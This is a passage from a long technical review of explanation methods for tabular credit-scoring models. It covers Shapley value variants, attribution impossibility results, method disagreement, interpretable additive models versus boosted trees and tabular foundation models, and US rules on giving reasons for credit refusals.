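An explanation can mislead because it doesn't match the model, because the model doesn't match the world, or because the reader draws a conclusion that neither supports. In the previous section, missed payments added 17.5 percentage points to applicant D's predicted risk of default. The lender may have miscalculated that figure. The figure may be correct, but the model may have learned a coincidental pattern in old loan records. Or the figure and the model may both be sound, and D may still wrongly conclude that one fewer missed payment would have secured the loan.

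Exact algorithms such as TreeSHAP address only whether an explanation matches the model, and they settle only part of that, because someone still has to choose what to compare each case with. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) describes a way to find reasons for credit refusals by comparing a rejected applicant with applicants who passed. The method sorts the columns into six blocks and swaps whole blocks between the rejected applicant's record and a passing applicant's. Six blocks have only 64 subsets, so 64 runs of the model give exact Shapley values for each comparison. These values add up to the whole difference in score between the two applicants, but that doesn't show that the lender chose suitable people for the comparison. A large contribution from the revolving credit block also doesn't show whether the problem was a high balance or a low credit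 limit.

### A column and its copy

Suppose the lender stores every applicant's income twice, in columns A and B, and the model uses only A. The average prediction is 0.20 and the prediction for D is 0.50.

| | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction with nothing known | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Prediction with A known | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Prediction with B known | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Prediction with both known | 0.50 | 0.50 |
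| Contribution of A | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Contribution of B | 0 | 0.15 |

The interventional version fills in A from other borrowers even when B is known, so B never makes a difference. The conditional version fills in A only from borrowers with the same B as D. Those borrowers all have D's income, so knowing B is as good as knowing A. Both calculations are exact, but only the conditional version gives B any credit.

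In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) call the interventional version "true to the model" and the conditional version "true to the data". The interventional version never credits a column that the model ignores, but it relies on made-up applicants whose two income figures differ. The conditional version avoids such applicants but credits a column that the model ignores.

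In one study of health records from 25,535 people, a linear model predicted death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index was not in the model, but the conditional values gave it importance because it is correlated with columns the model did use. Such values could help a lender check whether a model relies on stand-ins for a column it deliberately left out, such as sex. They would mislead anyone who took them as evidence that the model had used that column.

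Chen and colleagues argue that neither version is right in general, and they tested each on a task that should suit it. For the interventional version, they trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They ranked each applicant's columns by Shapley value and reset up to ten of them to the average, one at a time. Predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking than with the conditional one. This result was almost guaranteed, however. In a linear model with coefficients βᵢ and column averages μᵢ, the interventional value of column i is

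φᵢ = βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ),

which is exactly how much the score falls when xᵢ moves to μᵢ.

The other task used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. The model was a sparse linear one, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes because it shared the credit within each group, which would help a researcher choose genes to test next. A lender explaining a refusal has to explain the model that made the decision, so the interventional version fits better. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends the interventional version as the default for tables, and adding the conditional version when columns are related by construction.

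*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes another version that accounts for causation. If the lender copied B from A, B gets no credit, because changing B would not change A. If the lender copied A from B, the two share the credit. To use this version, the lender has to know the direction of causation, which can't be determined from the table alone.

Estimates of the conditional version can also be poor. Olsen and Christensen's TabPFN method did well on simulated tables whose true values they knew. When neighbouring columns had correlations of 0.5 or 0.9, it beat other flexible methods, though methods that assumed the correct bell-shaped distribution did better still. On a table of shellfish measurements with an average correlation of 0.89, treating the columns as independent gave an error score of 8.7, compared with 1.1 for TabPFN. (The score compares predictions from some of the columns with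 the prediction from all of them, so even perfect estimates would not bring it to zero.)

The method is weakest at explaining models made of trees, as the wine example showed. Olsen and Christensen attribute this to the jumps in a forest's predictions, which a smoother estimator blurs. On the wine data, some versions of TabPFN did no better than treating the columns as independent. On census data with a CatBoost model, though, TabPFN was only slightly behind tree-based estimators (about 0.029 against 0.027). A lender who wants conditional explanations of boosted trees should therefore probably use a tree-based estimator.

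### From a contribution to advice

Applicants often want to know what would have changed the decision. Suppose two models use only income, and both give D, who earns 35, a default risk of 0.50. For the past borrowers A, B and C, who earn 61, 44 and 28, both predict 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30. These predictions average 0.20, so the interventional contribution of D's income is 0.30 in both models. But between incomes of 35.5 and 40, one model predicts 0.25 and the other 0.70. Earning 36 would halve D's predicted risk under one model and raise it by 20 points under the other. The contributions are identical because none of the three past borrowers has an income in that range.

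Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that this problem is general. Their theorems cover every explanation method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if the contributions add up to the whole change in the prediction. With a linear method, if a model adds up a separate effect for each column, a column's contribution depends only on its own effect. Shapley values meet both conditions, and so does Integrated Gradients, a method for networks that adds up the slope of the prediction along a path from a baseline row to the applicant's.

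Bilodeau and colleagues framed the reader's task as a statistical test. The reader sees the contributions and has to decide, for instance, whether the prediction rises or falls with income near D. Someone who ignores the contributions and answers "rises" 70% of the time will be right in 70% of the cases where it rises and 30% of the cases where it falls. The two rates sum to 100% however often the guesser answers "rises". Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for flexible enough models, no rule based on complete and linear contributions can guarantee a higher sum.

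The main assumptions are that the model class can represent enough piecewise linear functions and that some background rows lie outside the range in question. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy the first assumption. The paper focuses on networks, but boosted trees could represent both models in the example with a few splits, so the problem applies to them too.

The theorem is a worst-case result, so a reader who assumes that risk falls steadily with income may still guess correctly most of the time, though without a guarantee. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in experiments on eight standard datasets. They point to a published analysis that concluded from Shapley values near zero that certain eligibility criteria for clinical trials "had no effect" on survival, which such values do not establish.

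They propose querying the model directly. The lender can raise D's income in the input and run the model again to see whether a higher income would help. This takes a few predictions with either trees or networks. It doesn't show whether D could earn more, or whether D's other columns would stay the same if D did.

Defenders of Shapley values can reply that these failures come from using the values to answer the wrong question. A Shapley value divides up the gap between D and the average borrower, and was never a measure of what a small change would do. Chen and colleagues, who include two of SHAP's creators, defend the two versions in a similar way, saying that each is meaningful in its proper context. The reply describes the mathematics fairly, but anyone who makes it concedes that Shapley values can't in general be used to answer the question applicants ask most. The LendingClub experiment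 doesn't show otherwise, because it used a linear model, a special case in which Bilodeau and colleagues agree that contributions are reliable.

### Methods that disagree

Two methods can also give different reasons for the same prediction by the same model. The one-unit network from the first section gives applicant C, who missed four payments and earns 28, a prediction of 34.4. Near C, each missed payment adds 5 points and each extra thousand euros of income subtracts 0.2. One common method, gradient × input, multiplies these slopes by C's values. Here it is next to the Shapley values with the average borrower as the baseline:

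| | Missed payments | Income | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | +20.0 | −5.6 | +14.4 |
| Shapley value | +11.4 | +3.0 | +14.4 |

The methods give opposite results for whether C's income raised or lowered the predicted risk, and both are correct. C's income lowers it compared with earning nothing and raises it compared with earning the average.

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

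The researchers then compared KernelSHAP, LIME and four gradient-based methods on two tables, one text dataset and one image dataset. LIME makes slightly altered copies of a row, runs the model on them and fits a simple linear model to the results. The tables were COMPAS, which describes 4,937 criminal defendants in seven columns, and a German credit table with 1,000 applicants and 20 columns.

For a neural network trained on COMPAS, ten of the 15 pairs of explanation methods ranked the columns in partly opposite orders (a negative rank correlation) for several defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on the credit table, perhaps because it has more columns to rank. It was at least as strong for the network as for logistic regression, and about the same for random forests as for boosted trees. These results give some reason to expect more disagreement from complicated models, but they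 do not allow a fair comparison of trees and networks because gradient methods cannot explain a tree's flat steps.

In a separate online study, 25 researchers and practitioners each saw five pairs of conflicting explanations for the COMPAS network and said which they would rely on. They chose KernelSHAP in two thirds of the disagreements in which it appeared. Krishna and colleagues also asked how they settled such conflicts in their own work. In 86% of the responses, participants gave an arbitrary rule, such as using a favourite method, or did not know.

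*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks so that different explanation methods agree more often. That may make the explanations less confusing, but the methods can agree and still all be wrong. Knowing which comparison each method makes would have helped the COMPAS participants more.

### Do explanations help people catch errors?

A faithful explanation of a wrong prediction can look as convincing as one of a right prediction. In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) trained logistic regression, random forests and XGBoost on 32 classification tables. They separated the rows that all three models got right from those that all three got wrong. They scored each explanation's faithfulness by altering columns and checking whether the prediction changed most when they altered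 the columns that the explanation gave the largest contributions. A perfect score is 1. Across bands of model accuracy, Kernel SHAP averaged between 0.28 and 0.57 on the correct predictions and between 0.21 and 0.53 on the wrong ones. The ranges overlap so much that a good faithfulness score is little evidence that the prediction is right.

User studies give little reason to expect that people will notice when the stated reasons make no sense. Krishna and colleagues cite work by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others, who found that supposedly interpretable models can make people worse at detecting and correcting a model's mistakes. People could see how these models worked, so a faulty post-hoc explanation cannot be to blame. Other studies they cite found that data scientists often misunderstand the explanation tools they use, and that misleading explanations can persuade experts to deploy racially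 biased models. A lender that relies on loan officers to catch errors should therefore test whether the officers catch more of them with explanations than without.

People can also manipulate explanations on purpose, and *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) notes that both LIME and SHAP are vulnerable to this.

### Equally accurate models, different reasons

The two trees for the loan table, which make the same predictions for different reasons, are a small example of model multiplicity. Many models can be about equally accurate on the same task and still differ in their predictions for individuals or in their explanations. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) reviews research on this problem.

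*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) measured how much explanations differ between models that predict the same class. The study trained XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost, a random forest and logistic regression on 24 datasets, and kept only the test rows that all five put in the same class, about 68% on average. For each row, it compared pairs of models by how their Shapley values ranked the columns. The rank correlation was below 0.5 in 35% of the 93,510 comparisons, and in 77% the two models differed on at least one of the three most important columns.

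A further experiment added neural networks (MLPs):

| Pair of models | Average rank correlation | Share of comparisons below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two linear models | 0.83 | 6.7% |
| Two tree models | 0.72 | 10.0% |
| Two neural networks | 0.55 | 34.4% |
| Linear model and trees | 0.53 | 40.1% |
| Neural network and trees | 0.51 | 48.8% |
| Neural network and linear model | 0.51 | 46.9% |

Two networks agreed with each other only a little more than a network agreed with trees. Retraining a network may therefore change the reasons given to an applicant almost as much as replacing it with trees would. Tree models agreed with each other more than networks did, which is a point in favour of trees for a lender that retrains often.

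The differences between families are probably less clear-cut than they look in the table. The models had to agree only on the class, so one model could put a defendant's risk at 51% and another at 95%. Logistic regression was also less accurate on average than XGBoost (79% against 83%). In the main experiment, the tree models' values came from TreeSHAP and the linear model's from KernelSHAP, and the two methods can define an absent column differently. When Thackshanaramana repeated the comparison with LIME on five datasets, the gap between tree–tree and tree–linear agreement was 0.08, compared with 0.26 in the main experiment. LIME approximates every model with a linear one, which may hide real differences, but the choice of explanation method clearly matters too.

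Correlated columns make some of this instability unavoidable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives the example of income and debt-to-income ratio, which are strongly correlated in lending data. One training run may produce a model that relies mostly on income, and another an equally good model that relies mostly on the ratio. A ranking of the columns that follows each model has to change between runs, while one that stays the same has to contradict one of the models or declare a tie. The paper gives a computer-checked proof that when equally good models rank the columns in opposite orders, no ranking can be at once faithful to each model, stable between runs and free of ties. Caraker and colleagues also found unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed.

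They recommend training at least 25 models, averaging the importance scores and reporting ties where the columns are too close to separate. In their results, this reduced reversals to below 1%. But if the lender uses only one of the 25 models to decide on loans, the averaged importance scores do not explain that model's decisions. The lender could base decisions on the average of all 25 models' loan scores. The average of their Shapley values would then explain that loan score exactly, since Shapley values add up across models.

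Rankings for a whole dataset can be steadier than those for individuals. In *Association of NT-proBNP/LVEF with angiographic coronary disease burden in acute myocardial infarction*, XGBoost and CatBoost ranked the columns almost identically, with a correlation of 0.98. *Explainable machine learning for breast cancer prediction in resource-constrained settings* reports correlations from 0.67 to 0.86 among XGBoost, LightGBM and a random forest. All three models ranked the same three columns highest, but one measure of smoothness came ninth for XGBoost and twentieth for the random forest. A middle rank is therefore weak evidence of how much a column matters in the disease.

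When two models are almost equally accurate, their accuracy gives a lender no basis for preferring one model's explanation to the other's. TabM and LightGBM, for example, practically tied on the benchmark table of American Express customers. Each explanation can correctly describe its own model, but it misleads when the lender presents it as the reason the applicant is risky, because an equally good model might have produced a different one.

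### Few comparisons include foundation models

The models that predict best have changed, and research on explanations has not caught up. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared boosted trees, single-table networks and tabular foundation models on both the stability and the faithfulness of their explanations. Thackshanaramana measured agreement but not faithfulness, and included no foundation models. Pereira and colleagues measured faithfulness and stability but tested no networks. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TabReliBench*, tested the reliability of foundation models on a large collection of tables, but they defined reliability as accurate probabilities and prediction intervals.

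It would be hard to compare explanations of TabPFN and tree models fairly. Explainers built for TabPFN, such as the one used in *Predicting student academic performance using TabPFN and SHAP*, drop columns and predict again, while TreeSHAP keeps the fitted trees. If the explanations differed, the cause could be the models or the explainers. Using one interventional method with the same background rows for every model would remove that ambiguity.

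The measures themselves can mislead as well. These are the ranges that Pereira and colleagues found for correct predictions, as averages within each band of model accuracy:

| Method | Faithfulness (higher is better) | Change after a small change in the row (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | −0.08 to 0.28 | 0.12 to 0.45 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.28 to 0.57 | 0.99 to 1.40 |
| Feature ablation | 0.81 to 0.94 | 0.07 to 0.64 |

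LIME was much more stable than Kernel SHAP but less faithful. Stability alone doesn't make an explanation good, since one that never changed would be perfectly stable. Kernel SHAP may have been unstable partly because it used only 200 samples per explanation, on tables with up to 1,776 columns. Feature ablation replaces one column at a time with its average and records how the prediction changes. The faithfulness test does nearly the same thing, so feature ablation's high score was nearly guaranteed.

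Researchers also use "faithfulness" in more than one sense. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026), which includes TabPFN-3 among its baselines, defines it as closeness to the true relationships between columns and outcomes. By that definition, an accurate explanation of a bad model would count as unfaithful.

The available evidence on foundation models is indirect. In *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning*, TabPFN's Shapley values were concentrated on the two informative columns of a synthetic table and were negligible for the random ones. Real tables rarely divide so clearly into informative and random columns. *Understanding Context Sampling in TabPFN on Small Tabular Datasets* (2026) drew 20 random sets of labelled rows from each of 15 datasets. On a diabetes table, the average AUROC was 0.74 with 16 rows and 0.87 with 256, and the results varied much less between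 the larger sets. The study measured only predictions, but Shapley values are calculated from predictions, so TabPFN's Shapley values for a refused loan probably also depend on which past borrowers the lender supplies, especially when there are few of them.

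## How much accuracy does an interpretable model give up?

A lender can avoid the problems of post-hoc explanation by using a model that people can read directly. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that this should be the normal choice wherever a prediction can seriously affect someone's life. Her premises are that explanations of an opaque model are always wrong somewhere, and that an interpretable model is usually about as accurate as an opaque one on structured data with meaningful columns. She wrote before tabular foundation models existed, so the second premise needs checking against newer results.

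### Rudin's argument

Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second, simpler model that imitates the opaque one. A perfect imitation would make the original unnecessary, so the explanation must differ from it somewhere, and one that matches 90% of the predictions is wrong about the other 10%. Even a close imitation can rely on different columns from the original. ProPublica journalists built a linear model to explain COMPAS, a proprietary risk score used in US bail and parole decisions, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend only on variables correlated with race, such as age and criminal history.

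This argument does not cover Shapley values, which are not a second model. TreeSHAP can divide a boosted-tree score among the columns exactly. But the result is still incomplete, because two models can give D's income the same contribution and respond in opposite ways if D gets a raise. The premise is safer if it claims only that an explanation of an opaque model is either approximate or leaves out much of what the model does.

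Rudin bases her premise about accuracy partly on her own work predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. Being able to read the models helped her team find mistakes in the data, and fixing those mistakes improved predictions more than any change of algorithm did.

Her other main example is a list of three rules that the CORELS algorithm learned from records in Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, which needs over 130 pieces of information per defendant. If each piece had a 1% chance of being mistyped, about 73% of the forms would contain at least one error.

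COMPAS is a weak baseline, however. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin notes that it would probably be interpretable if its owner published it. Because three rules can match it, courts could do without a secret formula, but this doesn't show that three rules can match boosted trees on other tabular datasets.

### One curve per column

A stronger candidate for replacing boosted trees is the generalised additive model, which gives each column its own curve and adds up the results. The version with pairwise terms has the form

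score = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

Here f₀ is a starting value, fᵢ is the curve for column i, and fᵢⱼ is the surface for columns i and j. In classification, the score is in log-odds, which the logistic function converts to a probability.

The explainable boosting machine, or EBM, learns these curves with boosted trees. It cycles through the columns many times, each time adding a small tree that splits only on the current column. Each tree corrects part of the error left by the trees before it. All the trees for income add up to a single step-shaped curve, even if there are thousands of them. The EBM also selects the pairs of columns that seem most useful and fits a surface to each pair in the same way.

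Suppose an EBM trained on the lender's records gives applicant D these invented values:

| Term | D's value | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | −1.39 |
| Missed payments | 2 | +0.80 |
| Income (€ thousand) | 35 | +0.35 |
| Age | 41 | −0.10 |
| Postcode | 9711 | +0.04 |
| Missed payments and income together | 2 and 35 | +0.30 |
| Total | | 0.00 |

A score of zero means a 50% probability of default. The lender can also read from the two plots what would have happened with one missed payment, which Shapley values cannot in general show. If the curve is at +0.20 there and the surface at +0.10, the total falls to −0.80 and the probability to 31%. As *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability* (2022) points out, the plots of an additive model describe exactly how it computes a prediction, although surfaces are harder to read than curves.

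An EBM is a boosted-tree model whose trees are restricted to make it readable. *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning* (2024) applies a similar restriction to ordinary boosting. A tree of depth two uses at most two columns on any path, so a sum of such trees also breaks down into curves and surfaces. The paper reports that these ensembles can predict better than an EBM. Interpretability therefore depends more on how a model is restricted than on whether it is made of trees.

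Neural networks can be restricted in the same way. A neural additive model trains a separate small network for each column and adds up the outputs. In the experiments of *ProtoNAM* (2024), additive models made of networks were less accurate than those made of boosted trees. One possible reason is that networks have difficulty fitting sudden jumps, and an additive model can't use other columns to get around this. *BAM* (2026) further restricts each term to a compact formula, because a free-form curve can be hard to interpret on its own.

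An additive model's curves show exactly what it computes, but different curves can predict equally well (model multiplicity). If the lender stores income twice, the income curve can be split between the two copies in any way without changing the predictions. John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, reviews several problems of this kind and urges restraint in calling such models interpretable. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, found that different training algorithms can produce equally accurate additive models that contradict each other, and that models using only a few columns can miss patterns and treat rare groups unfairly.

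### Scorecards and short rule lists

Scorecards are even simpler. Rudin gives an example, which a judge could add up by hand, for predicting arrest within three years of release from prison. It adds a point for each of four facts, such as being 18 to 24 or having at least two prior arrests, and subtracts one for being 40 or older. A total of 0 means a risk of 26.9%, and a total of 3 means 88.1%. Each point multiplies the odds of arrest by about 2.7.

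Finding a good scorecard or rule list is harder than using one. CORELS searches for the list with the lowest value of

share of training rows misclassified + λ × number of rules.

With λ at 0.01, an extra rule is worth including only if it corrects at least 1% of the training rows. The number of possible rule lists is enormous, but mathematical shortcuts let CORELS find the best one for the Broward County data in under a minute. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to produce small models took much longer to train.

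In the same study, EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, were consistently the most accurate interpretable models for regression. For classification, no method was consistently the most accurate, and the properties of a dataset did not predict which would work best, so a lender predicting default would have to try several.

### The pneumonia case

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes the best-known example of a readable model exposing a dangerous error. The aim was to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home. Models trained on past records associated asthma with a lower risk of death.

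The pattern was real. Hospitals had sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others with pneumonia. But a hospital that sent them home because of their low predicted risk would have taken away the care that kept their risk low.

An additive model has a separate term for asthma, so a doctor can see that the term lowers the predicted risk and can set it to zero or above. Deleting the asthma column and retraining would be less reliable, because the model could learn the same pattern from other columns correlated with asthma. Choosing the term's value requires medical judgement, since the records contain little evidence of how these patients would have fared without intensive care.

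A standard accuracy test would not have revealed the error, because a random split puts the same pattern into the test rows. Correcting the model would therefore, if anything, lower its score. Some of an opaque model's apparent gain in accuracy may come from such patterns, which doctors would want to remove.

The case is weaker as an argument against post-hoc explanation, because Shapley values could also have shown that asthma lowered an opaque model's predictions, if someone had looked. But the opaque model would have been harder to fix, because a large ensemble mixes splits on asthma with splits on other columns and has no single term to edit.

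### Typical gaps and worst cases

Erickson and colleagues included the EBM in the first TabArena leaderboard in 2025. With each model represented by its best version, the EBM came eleventh of 16, behind all three main boosted-tree models but ahead of random forests. Its Elo was 1292, compared with 1489 for CatBoost and 1569 for RealMLP, the leader. At those ratings, it should beat CatBoost on about 24% of datasets and RealMLP on about 17%.

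The EBM's error was moderately higher. Its improvability was 14.4%, compared with 7.6% for CatBoost and 6.4% for RealMLP, which means CatBoost's errors were roughly 7% lower than the EBM's and RealMLP's roughly 9% lower. All three results come from averaging several tuned configurations. A single tuned EBM, which is easier to present to a regulator, was slightly worse, at 15.0%.

These averages combine two very different groups of tables:

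| Table and measure | EBM | CatBoost | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit, AUROC (higher is better) | 0.787 | 0.795 | 0.796 |
| Give Me Some Credit, AUROC | 0.865 | 0.867 | 0.867 |
| Credit card default, AUROC | 0.784 | 0.785 | 0.788 |
| Home equity credit, AUROC | 0.799 | 0.798 | 0.801 |
| Coupons offered to drivers, AUROC | 0.807 | 0.844 | 0.852 |
| Phishing websites, log loss (lower is better) | 0.357 | 0.239 | 0.222 |
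| Protein structure, root mean squared error | 4.226 | 3.383 | 2.912 |
| Aircraft wing noise, root mean squared error | 1.935 | 1.330 | 1.074 |

On the four credit tables, the EBM was within 0.01 of the best model. On the wing noise table, its error was 45% higher than CatBoost's and 80% higher than that of the best model, a version of TabPFN. On the phishing table, it did no better than a linear model.

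Interactions among three or more columns are one possible cause of such large gaps. Suppose an outcome occurs exactly when an odd number of three yes-or-no columns are yes, and all combinations are equally common. Given any two of the columns, the chance of the outcome is still 50%, so a model built from curves and pairwise surfaces can do no better than guess, while a tree of depth three gets every case right. Real tables are rarely this extreme, but wing noise depends on several physical quantities acting together, whereas the risk factors in credit data may have mostly additive effects.

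Other comparisons also find that the accuracy gap is typically small. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) compared seven additive models with seven common alternatives, including XGBoost and CatBoost, on 20 datasets. They concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. That is a fair conclusion about what is possible, but an interpretable model could still be much less accurate on a particular dataset. In *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025) reviewed 143 papers that compared additive models with neural networks on 430 datasets. They found no consistent winner on the most common measures, though a review of published applications lags behind the newest networks.

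*Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026), one of the latest studies, reports the most favourable result for additive models. It tested a pairwise additive model built from smooth curves on the 300 datasets of the TALENT collection. The model ranked in the top third of about 30 models and performed comparably to LightGBM, CatBoost and RealMLP.

The model is also harder to read because it includes a surface for every pair of columns. For a table with 50 columns, that means 1,225 surfaces as well as 50 curves. Each surface can be inspected, but nobody could check all 1,225 the way doctors could check the term for asthma. A version without the pairs did worse.

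Dimitriadis and colleagues also tested the models on unfamiliar data by removing a connected region from the interior of each of 40 regression datasets and testing on the removed rows. Accuracy fell less for the additive model than for LightGBM (p = 0.006). A smooth curve can continue across a gap in the data, while a tree's prediction stays constant between thresholds. The test covers only this kind of gap, so it's weak evidence of how the models would perform on next year's borrowers or in a new geographic region.

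### Does the premise survive foundation models?

The gap has grown since Rudin wrote. TabPFN-3.5's errors on TabArena were about 10% lower than CatBoost's, and CatBoost's were about 7% lower than the EBM's. Together, these results suggest that TabPFN-3.5's errors are roughly a sixth lower than an EBM's, although this estimate combines averages from two versions of the leaderboard. If the lender's EBM has an AUROC of 0.80, cutting its error by a sixth would raise the AUROC to about 0.83.

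On the four credit tables, early foundation models gained much less. The best results from TabPFN version 2 and TabICL were at most 0.005 above the EBM's, so Rudin's premise held up well for lending at least until 2025.

When an additive model matches boosted trees, the table may still contain signal that neither found. On a table about bankrupt Polish companies, the EBM had an AUROC of 0.964 in 2025 and CatBoost had 0.960, so an analyst comparing the two would have concluded that the interpretable model gave up no accuracy. TabPFN version 2 reached 0.981, and by September 2026 the leading systems had passed 0.997, which put them less than a tenth as far from a perfect score of 1 as the EBM was.

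Rudin accepts opaque models as a way to find out what accuracy is possible, and she expects analysts to go back and improve their columns. If a foundation model does much better than an EBM, an analyst can look for the missing pattern, perhaps a ratio of two columns, and add it as a new column. The EBM can then learn a curve for it. This could close much of the gap if the pattern is simple enough to name, but it may not be.

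The premise is therefore still a reasonable first guess for credit tables and other data with carefully chosen columns, but it is no longer safe as a general rule. The only way to know the accuracy gap on a particular table is to train both kinds of model on it.

### Copying a foundation model

*TabPFN-2.5* (2025) introduced Prior Labs' distillation tool, which trains an MLP or a tree ensemble to imitate the foundation model. *Pocket Foundation Models* (2026) likewise distils foundation models into boosted trees. *TabDistill* (2025) is meant for tables with few labelled rows. It uses a transformer's internal summary of those rows to produce a small MLP, then trains the MLP on the same rows for 100 passes.

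Rudin objects to presenting an imperfect copy as an explanation of the original model. That objection no longer applies if the lender uses the copy to make its decisions, because the copy's differences from the original then affect only its accuracy.

Distillation loses some accuracy, since Prior Labs claims to retain only "most" of it, and usually adds no transparency. An ensemble of hundreds of trees is opaque whether it learned from past loans or from TabPFN. The lender gains speed and, with trees, can use TreeSHAP. To get a model that people can read, the lender would have to distil into a scorecard, a short tree or an additive model. The copy would then have that model's limits, including the large accuracy gaps on tables like the one about wing noise.

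*Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) uses a foundation model only to choose which interactions an additive model should include. This could help when an EBM picks the wrong pairs or when there are too many possible pairs to search. The final model remains readable if it includes few interactions, but it misses any pattern that the chosen terms cannot express.

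### Foundation models that produce curves

GAMformer, which Mueller and colleagues introduced in 2024, builds the restriction into the foundation model. According to *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026), it was the first foundation model for additive models. GAMformer estimates a curve for each column from the labelled rows in a single pass, without training on the new table. Its prediction is the sum of the curves, so a lender could plot them and check D's score as with an EBM.

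The network that draws the curves is still opaque, but this matters less because anyone can check the finished curves and test their predictions. However, it is hard to explain why the network drew a dip at 40 in the income curve, and the curves may reflect the network's synthetic training tables as well as the lender's records. A sum of single-column curves also leaves out interactions, so D's missed payments would count the same at every income.

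ShapPFN, the foundation model with built-in explanations, also adds up one number per column, but the number for income can depend on D's other columns. This lets it represent interactions, but leaves the lender with no fixed income curve to inspect or edit for all applicants. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* explores a third form of explanation, based on the training rows behind each prediction. Like TabPFN-3's attention weights, this shows whose outcomes counted but not why.

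### The case for tested performance

Some philosophers hold that a model doesn't have to be interpretable if it performs reliably, a view known as reliabilism. Doctors prescribe some drugs without fully understanding how they work, because trials have shown that they are effective. By the same reasoning, a hospital or lender may trust an opaque model that has passed good tests.

The case for choosing accuracy over interpretability is strongest where the accuracy gap is large. A less accurate diagnostic model misses patients whom a better one would have found, and those patients are harmed so that others can understand the model. A borrower wrongly refused by a transparent scorecard can see the reason but still doesn't get the loan. Rudin's argument avoids this conflict only if her premise about accuracy holds.

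Grote (2023) questions the comparison to medicine because evidence of a model's performance carries over to new settings much less readily than evidence from a randomised drug trial. The pneumonia model would have performed well on past patients but could have harmed future ones. Lenders have a similar difficulty, since they observe repayment only for loans they granted. A test on those loans gives little evidence of whether the applicants they used to refuse would repay.

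This problem limits how far an ordinary accuracy test can justify an opaque model, but it doesn't rule out better tests. A hospital could run a trial in which some doctors use the model and others do not, then compare their patients' outcomes. Such a trial would also be worth running for an interpretable model, because doctors can read a curve and still miss an error in it.

Rudin proposes two rules for high-stakes decisions. The stricter would forbid an opaque model wherever an interpretable one performs equally well. The weaker would require anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. A reliabilist could accept the weaker rule, since it requires only more testing. Under that rule, the lender would have to train an EBM on the same loans as TabPFN and publish both results.

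## What must a deployer be able to explain, and can each model supply it?

A company that uses a model to make decisions about people may have to give them reasons or explain the procedure. It may also need to show a regulator that the model works. Lending is a good example because both the United States and Europe have specific rules for credit refusals. None of the rules below forbids an opaque model, but some are much easier to meet with one kind of model than with another.

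### Reasons for a refusal in the United States

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, gives a lender 30 days after an application is complete to notify the applicant of its decision. If the lender refuses credit, it must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant about the right to request them. Saying that the applicant fell short of a qualifying score is not enough.

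The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sets out the details in its official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*. The reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender may not leave out any principal reason. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason. Listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. If a bankruptcy triggers an automatic refusal, the lender must name the bankruptcy, whatever the model would have predicted.

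Regulation B requires a short, accurate list of factors, and a lender can use an opaque model if it can identify those factors.

The CFPB addressed this directly in two circulars, both of which it withdrew on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* list. Circular 2022-03 confirmed that the duty applies in full to complex algorithms, and Circular 2023-03 dealt with the use of sample forms. According to the National Consumer Law Center's summary, *Federal Agency Interpretation*, the notice withdrew 67 documents without questioning the content of any of them.

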